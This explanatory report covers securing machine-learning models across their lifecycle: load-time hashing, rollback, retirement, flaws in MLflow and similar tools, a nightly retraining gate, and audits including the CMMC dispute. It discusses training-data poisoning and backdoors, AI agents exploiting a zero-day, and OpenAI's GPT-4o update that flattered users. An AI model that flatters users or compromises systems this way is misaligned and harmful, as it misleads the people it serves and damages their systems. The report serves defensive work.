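The check has to finish before the loading program opens the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports previously unknown flaws in loading methods, including some that their makers promoted as secure. At a gigabyte per second, hashing the insurer's 16-gigabyte model takes 16 seconds. A one-terabyte model would take about 17 minutes, so a laboratory would have to split the work across machines.

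As well as checking the hash, the server should check in the registry that the version is still approved, because a version the insurer has withdrawn can still have a matching hash.

ETSI requires system operators to keep a log. This log should record the model version behind every decision, so that operators can find the letters a bad version sorted. To identify each letter, the log needs only its record number, not its text.

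Alerts depend on knowing what is normal. Suppose the model sorts 3,000 letters a day and normally marks 20% of them (600) as urgent. Chance alone would rarely take the count below 534 or above 666. Real counts vary more, because a storm can double the number of urgent claims. The insurer should therefore base its alert limits on data from past months. During a storm, a fall in urgent letters should worry it more than a rise. ETSI recommends watching for gradual changes as well as sudden ones, which means comparing this week's results with those from the week the model was approved as well as with last week's.

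These counts won't reveal a backdoor that affects three letters a day. A clerk who rereads 50 random "routine" letters each day probably won't find it either, but will notice many ordinary failures that don't change the total.

### Rollback and incident response

Rollback means returning to an earlier version. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. A requirement could read: *the insurer can return to the last approved version, with its settings and supporting files, within one hour.* The team should rehearse this every quarter, because an old model may not work with software that has changed since.

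In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable, but it had already reduced the problem the night before by changing the system prompt (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). A quick partial fix like this is worth preparing in advance.

Rollback can also reintroduce old problems. OpenSSF warns against updating to an old and potentially vulnerable model, and an intruder might trigger a rollback to restore one. The registry should therefore mark which earlier versions are still safe to restore, and the team should remove a version's mark when it discovers a flaw in that version or has to stop using it after an erasure request. If no safe version is left, the clerks sort letters by hand.

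ETSI requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans. A plan for a suspect model should start by pausing retraining, so bad data can't enter the next version. The team then copies the suspect weights, data and logs before restoring anything, since a rollback can destroy evidence.

The insurer also needs to check the decisions the bad version already made. If that version was in service for six days, it sorted 18,000 letters and may have marked 14,400 as routine. One clerk would need about seven weeks to reread those, so the insurer can run the restored version on them and have clerks start with the letters it marks urgent.

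### Retiring a model

When a company retires a model, ETSI requires it to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. That provision doesn't mention weights or caches (copies that programs keep to save time), so the insurer should add both to its own requirement. For example, the training pipeline may cache letters already converted to numbers, and each server may cache the weights on its own disk. Rented disks are hard to wipe reliably, but if the insurer encrypted everything on them, destroying the key makes the remaining copies unreadable.

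The insurer should also remove the model's accounts, secrets and network permissions, since nobody will be watching them. It should keep the registry entry, hashes and test reports, marked "retired", so that servers refuse to load the version and the insurer can answer later questions about it. If a customer is suing over a delayed claim, the insurer may have to keep the weights until the case ends. If a contract requires deletion before then, the lawyers should settle the conflict before anyone deletes anything.

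After disposal, an engineer should search all company storage for files whose hashes match the retired model's and try to load that version on a server.

### Why attackers target registries, trackers and pipeline tools

Every requirement above relies on tools that an attacker may control. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) notes that experiment trackers hold data and credentials, and that much of the software around AI models is young, changes quickly and runs outside hardened production environments. A registry or pipeline tool can affect which model goes into service, so an intruder who controls one may be able to change that model without touching the training cluster.

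MLflow, a widely used tracker and registry, had several serious flaws in 2026. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, describes a missing permission check that let users overwrite each other's stored files. The insurer's hash check at loading would catch a model altered this way. Another GCVE (2026) entry describes a login bypass that let outsiders submit or cancel jobs and insert false activity records into experiments. The hash check would not catch an approval based on false records, so the insurer should keep the test results used for each approval outside the tracker.

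A third flaw let outsiders use an exposed MLflow server to reach internal services and steal temporary cloud credentials. Scanning for exposed servers began within hours of the flaw receiving its public identifier on 17 August, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (2026). Two days later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are using, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) records. A company that allows seven days for critical fixes would have patched too late if its MLflow server was open to the internet.

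Sometimes there is no fix to install. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) describes a default administrator password that a researcher reported in October 2025. The advisory became public in February 2026, but the fix it now lists, version 3.16.1, came out after the August flaw. Changing the password on the first day would have been a better defence than waiting for a fix.

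MLflow is not unusual. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, collected 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 18 AI infrastructure projects and found the same kinds in several of them:

| Weakness | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Ways around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Servers tricked into fetching addresses an attacker chose | 11 | 7 |
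| Unsafe loading of model files | 9 | 5 |

These projects often build similar functions independently and make similar mistakes. The researchers' system used known flaws to find more than 20 new ones. So when a flaw in one tool becomes public, the insurer should check whether its other tools do the same job in the same way.

Attackers are using such flaws. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists Kestra, a tool for running automated workflows, among September's additions to the CISA list. In November, CISA added a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. AI agents had used the flaw to take full control of machines before a fix existed, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026). Intruders often have ordinary aims, such as stealing credentials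 and mining cryptocurrency, which Gund and Maniath (2026) found in attacks on exposed AI systems in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*.

Owners sometimes expose AI tools to the public internet. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) quotes a developer's warning that one launch option had exposed more than 1,000 copies of ComfyUI, an image-generation tool, in this way.

The insurer could require that no registry, tracker or pipeline tool accepts connections from the internet, has a default password or can obtain credentials beyond those its task needs. This would have blocked most of the attacks above, but it gives less protection against someone with a stolen login. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites research by IBM's X-Force team showing that attackers with valid credentials could poison data and steal models on three commercial platforms, so the trainer's account should not be able to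 release anything.

### A model that retrains every night

Suppose the insurer starts retraining its model every night on corrections from its 40 claims clerks. Training ends at four in the morning, and the clerks start work at eight.

If a model is retrained every night and two people each spend four hours reviewing each version, the reviews take 2,920 hours a year, or about 1.7 full-time jobs. A company with 20 such models would need 34 people working at night. On most nights they would only compare test scores, which a program can do just as well.

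ETSI requires developers to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback. It also recommends new security testing for "major" updates, but a month of nightly updates can change a model a great deal even if none of them looks major. The insurer can catch this gradual change by comparing each new version with the last one that people approved. Each night's training also starts from that approved version and uses all corrections made since its approval, so the team can remove a bad batch of corrections and train again.

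The gate below tests each version on 2,000 trusted letters, 400 of them urgent, and on the previous day's 3,000 letters. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Check | Reference | Limit for automatic release | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share of new corrections from one clerk | – | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Urgent letters missed, out of 400 | 28 | 37 | 31 | 35 |
| Burst-pipe letters missed, out of 40 | 2 | 4 | 3 | **9** |
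| Routine letters marked urgent, out of 1,600 | 80 | 110 | 84 | 78 |
| Previous day's letters sorted differently from the reference, out of 3,000 | – | 150 | 66 | 81 |
| Invented letters the model can reproduce, out of 50 planted in training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | | | Released | Held |

To calculate the limit of 37, suppose two equally good versions usually disagree on 16 of the urgent letters, and each is equally likely to be right. The new version would then miss ten or more extra letters by chance about once in 100 nights, so a limit of nine extra misses stops few good versions. The insurer can find its own figure by training several times on the same data and measuring how much the results vary.

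Because the gate compares each version with a fixed reference, it allows at most nine extra misses in total. If it compared each version with the previous night's, it could allow nine more every night, or 90 after ten nights.

Wednesday's version passed the overall test because its seven extra misses were too few to stand out among 400 letters. All seven missed letters were about burst pipes, which is why important groups of letters need their own limits. A reviewer then finds that 31 of the night's 340 corrections came from one clerk's account, and that each marked a burst-pipe letter as routine. The reviewer removes all 31, whether they were a mistake or poisoning, and Tuesday's version stays in service.

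The rule for when a person must step in could read:

*A retrained version may enter service automatically only if it passes every check and nothing except the training data has changed. A person must decide if a check fails, if anyone has changed the code, settings, original model or limits, or if 30 days have passed since people last approved a reference. Until that person decides, the current version stays in service. After two failures in a row, retraining stops until someone finds the cause.*

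If each of the five checks with a margin wrongly stops one good version in 100, the gate will hold at most about 18 good versions a year. Including the 12 monthly reviews, people would examine about 30 versions a year, which would take 240 hours instead of 2,920. A change to a limit should require two people and take effect the following night, so that nobody can raise a limit to let a held version through.

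Keeping the current version isn't always safe. If a flood brings a kind of letter the model wasn't trained on, the current version may be worse than the new one held at the gate. The person on duty needs the authority to release the new version or send those letters straight to the clerks.

A release gate also can't catch a fault that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Its prepared tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block launches over such concerns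 even when the metrics look good.

Users' approval had influenced both the training and the trial, so the trial was a poor test of whether the model was pleasing people too much. The insurer would repeat this mistake if it built its trusted set from the clerks' corrections, because agreeing with the feedback that trained it would then help the model pass the gate. The two senior clerks who label the trusted letters should work separately from the other 40 and add recent letters every month. They should also read a sample of the model's decisions each week, and the check should fail if either of them thinks something is wrong.

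## Checking that requirements are met

The insurer's nightly gate tests each new model. The insurer also has to check that the gate works and that the other requirements in its register are met.

In a self-assessment, the people who run a system check it against the requirements. In an internal audit, employees who don't run the system check it and report to senior management. In independent certification, an outside firm checks the organisation against a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. In attack testing, specialists try to break in or get data out.

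### What each form of checking can show

Self-assessment is cheap enough to repeat every month, and the staff doing it know where to find what they need to check. But they have a conflict of interest, because a problem they report may be their own mistake. The Cyber AB (2026), the body that accredits assessment firms for US defence contractors, admitted that its own self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" of later outside checks. It blamed this partly on the conflict of interest.

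An internal auditor has less reason than the data team to hide the team's mistakes, but works for the same managers and may know little about machine learning. A certificate gives customers stronger evidence than the company's word, although the company usually pays the certifier. Attack testing gives the clearest proof of a weakness, because a tester who steals a dummy letter has shown that the controls can be beaten. A failed attack proves much less, because a real intruder may have more time or skill than the tester.

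Suppose the insurer wants to check that *training copies of customers' letters exist only in the dedicated environments*, as ETSI requires.

| Form of checking | Evidence it would seek | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The data team's list of every place it keeps letters, with the settings that block downloads | A copy the team has forgotten |
| Internal audit | A search of laptops, shared drives and live servers for phrases from 50 random letters | Copies on personal devices or at suppliers |
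| Independent certification | The written rule, the approved list of environments and a sample of access records | Anything outside the sample or the certificate's scope |
| Attack testing | An attempt to copy dummy letters out, using a data scientist's login | An old copy on a drive the testers never open |

The internal audit would probably find a spreadsheet of letters that someone saved in March. It would not show whether an intruder could make a new copy tonight, which the attack test checks. The insurer could run the search every month and pay for an attack test once a year.

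### Instruments for AI development

ETSI TS 104 216 is the companion document for assessing conformity with EN 304 223. Wired-Gov described it as still in development in January 2026, so a company should check its status before promising a customer an assessment based on it. A common method would help because assessors can interpret some of the standard's provisions differently. One might fail the insurer for retraining on letters that also exist in the live claims system, while another might accept the insurer's reading that the rule covers only training copies. Without an agreed method, the insurer should write down its own test for each mandatory provision and what counts as a pass.

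ISO writes the standards but leaves certification to independent firms. Customers should look for a firm that a national accreditation body has approved. For ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001, the auditor first reviews the organisation's documents and then checks whether it follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets extra requirements for firms that certify AI management systems.

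Both certificates cover a management system. The insurer's auditor would check that someone had decided where letters may be kept, and that the records the auditor examined matched that decision. The auditor wouldn't normally search every drive.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) are closer to the daily work of building models. Auditors first obtain a complete inventory of the models the company developed or changed during the period, then compare it with training logs and deployment pipelines, which makes it harder for the company to leave a model off the list. They also confirm that any outside audit covered the training environments and data pipelines, and that the company fixed earlier findings. However, the guidelines leave a lot to judgement. For example, auditors of secure development are to examine "a representative sample"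 of models, with no sample size specified.

### The Pentagon's suspension of third-party certification

The US government and its critics disagree about whether self-assessment is good enough for defence contractors. The Pentagon's CMMC certification programme requires contractors to prove that they meet existing rules for protecting sensitive unclassified information. The outcome matters to AI developers because the Pentagon's planned AI security framework must build on schemes such as CMMC.

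The first phase began in November 2025 and relies on self-assessment. Under the second, due on 10 November 2026, new contracts would have started to require certificates from outside assessors. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase and kept the first. In its official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War blamed compliance costs and paperwork for driving innovative companies out of defence work. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, added that there were too few assessors to meet the November date, according to Lopez's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026).

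The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) estimated that compliance could cost a small firm about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. Davies put the cost of the later phases for small and medium-sized firms at more than $7 billion a year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*.

By SBA's figures, firms still face about two-thirds of the cost after the suspension, because they still have to do the security work. The price of the assessment itself is uncertain. PreVeil, which sells compliance software, estimates it at $30,000 to $50,000, far below the $205,200 difference between SBA's two figures.

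SBA's count of about 100 approved assessors for more than 120,000 small firms is a little misleading, since it refers to assessment companies. The Cyber AB counts more than 1,100 individual assessors, but there still seems to be a shortage. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026) put the number of certificates at 1,074 at the end of March, and the Cyber AB put it at about 2,000 in mid-August. At that pace, roughly 200 a month, issuing another 118,000 would take almost 50 years. But some of those firms would have needed only a self-assessment, and the Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028.

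The Cyber AB, which has an obvious interest in outside assessments, replied that self-assessment had already failed in the defence industry, even though contractors risked prosecution for false claims. It also pointed out that about 80% of the assessment companies are small businesses that have to meet the same standard. Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*. Rishikof (2026), in *Rulemaking by Memo*, objected to how the Pentagon acted, warning that a suspension by memo might not survive in court.

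One recent case supports the critics. In June 2026, LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, paid $507,144 to settle allegations that it had knowingly billed the Navy without meeting the security requirements in its contracts. Secureframe reports that government assessors had given the company a score of −170 on a scale from −203 to 110.

A penalty of that size may not deter a firm that considers only money. If ignoring the requirements saves $388,600 and getting caught costs $507,144, cheating pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 77%. This calculation leaves out lost contracts and damage to the firm's reputation, and SBA's figure is at the high end. Still, it suggests that self-assessment needs frequent spot checks, and the Pentagon has promised only "select" government assessments during the pause.

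Davies made a better argument in September, that "compliance doesn't equal security" because it is a check at one point in time (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). That is a fair criticism of a certificate that lasts three years, but it applies equally to the self-assessments that the Pentagon kept. The Cyber AB also wants the programme to reward continuous monitoring and make attack testing affordable, so the two sides are fairly close on this point.

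More than half of those who responded to the Pentagon's request for comments favoured the pause, according to Davies. By late October, the task force reviewing the programme had outlined short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). The outside checks were still on hold in early December, when a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon, accusing it of bypassing public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026). Suppliers may need a certificate despite the pause. Elbit America, a large contractor, told its suppliers in July that existing requirements for outside assessments might still apply.

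PreVeil proposes that small firms assess themselves with evidence that others can audit, while larger ones continue to get certificates. A similar split would suit AI development. The insurer can rely on its own monthly tests and an occasional outside check, but a laboratory whose model weights would interest a foreign government should not be the only one assessing its security.

### Whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches

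There is little evidence that certification prevents breaches. The Cyber AB argues that its certificates improve security but gives no breach rates for firms with and without them. The evidence for self-assessment is no stronger. The Pentagon asked industry whether self-assessments improve security in practice, one of seven questions listed by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

The British government has cited insurance data in which organisations using the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme made 92% fewer claims. Careful firms may be more likely to join the scheme, so the controls may not explain the whole difference. The scheme's basic certificate also relies on a self-assessment that an outside body reviews, so the figure doesn't show whether a full outside audit would do better.

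A fairer test would compare certified defence contractors with uncertified ones of similar size and work. The Pentagon should have some of the data, because contractors must report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Even then, certified firms might report more breaches because they monitor their systems better and notice more. For now, a customer can treat a certificate as decent evidence that somebody checked the controls, but only weak evidence of how likely a breach is.

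### How a company can pass an audit and still have a serious weakness

An honest, competent audit can still miss a serious weakness. The American retailer Target passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, and about two months later intruders began stealing the details of some 40 million payment cards.

Auditors rarely have time to check everything. Suppose the insurer has 400 storage folders, and four contain letters that shouldn't be there. An auditor who opens 25 folders at random has only a 23% chance of finding any of the four. Sampling works well for common faults, such as managers forgetting to review access, but it is a poor way to find a single open folder, even though one may be all an intruder needs.

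The weak part may also be outside the scope the company chose for its certificate. If the insurer left out the notebooks, the auditor has no reason to examine them.

A yearly audit can miss short-lived violations. If a data scientist copies letters to a laptop and deletes them ten days later, the audit has about a 3% chance of falling within those ten days. Staff also tend to tidy up before an audit they know about. Some audits reduce this problem by covering a period instead of a single day. A SOC 2 Type II report, for example, describes how well a service company's controls worked over several months, though the auditor still relies on samples.

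### Continuous evidence from pipeline logs

The insurer's pipeline can produce evidence every time it trains a model. It could log the dataset version, where the data was stored, which account opened it and where the checkpoints went. A program would compare each entry with the list of permitted environments and alert someone to any mismatch. This checks every run instead of a sample, and cuts the delay before someone notices a problem from months to hours.

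The program can check only what the logs contain. A letter that someone photographs or pastes into an email never passes through the pipeline, so the insurer still needs its monthly search. If no alerts arrive, the program may have stopped working. The insurer should therefore treat a missing log as a failure, and an engineer should regularly put a dummy letter in a forbidden folder to check that it triggers an alert. The insurer should keep these logs in the same protected storage as its other security logs.

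Outside auditors can use these records too. If the job scheduler shows 240 training runs in a quarter but only 232 have a complete record, the auditor can ask about the other eight, which are more likely to reveal a problem than eight chosen at random.

### Measures worth tracking

A few numbers, calculated the same way each month, can show whether security is getting better or worse.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
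|---|---|---|
| Time to revoke an exposed secret | Time the old secret stopped working − time of exposure | 12:30 − 09:00 = 3.5 hours |
| Record coverage | Training runs with a complete record ÷ all runs in the scheduler's log | 232 ÷ 240 = 97% |
| Exposure from stray copies | Sum, over all copies, of letters × days outside the permitted environments | (20 × 30) + (5,000 × 2) = 10,600 letter-days |
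| Control tests passed | Tests passed ÷ tests due | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% |
| Overdue exceptions | Exceptions past their end date ÷ all open exceptions | 2 ÷ 8 = 25% |

If the insurer passed all nine control tests it ran but skipped three that were due, dividing passes by tests run would give a score of 100%. Dividing by tests due would give 75%, because each skipped test counts as a failure.

Averages can hide the worst cases. Suppose five secrets leak. The team revokes four of them after one, two, two and three hours, but the fifth still works after 136 days, as LiteLLM's master key did. If the team averages only the revoked secrets, it gets two hours, which looks excellent. It should report the share revoked within the four-hour limit, here 80%, and the age of the oldest exposed secret that still works. Both should be measured from when the secret leaked, even if nobody noticed until later, because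 an intruder could have used it from that moment.

Staff may also improve a number without improving security. A team that wants to report fewer stray copies can search fewer drives, so the insurer should publish the share of storage it searched alongside the number of copies it found. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines tell auditors to check whether security measures influence decisions to release a model or roll it back. The insurer could refuse to release any model whose training run has no complete record, which would give the team a good reason to find the missing eight.
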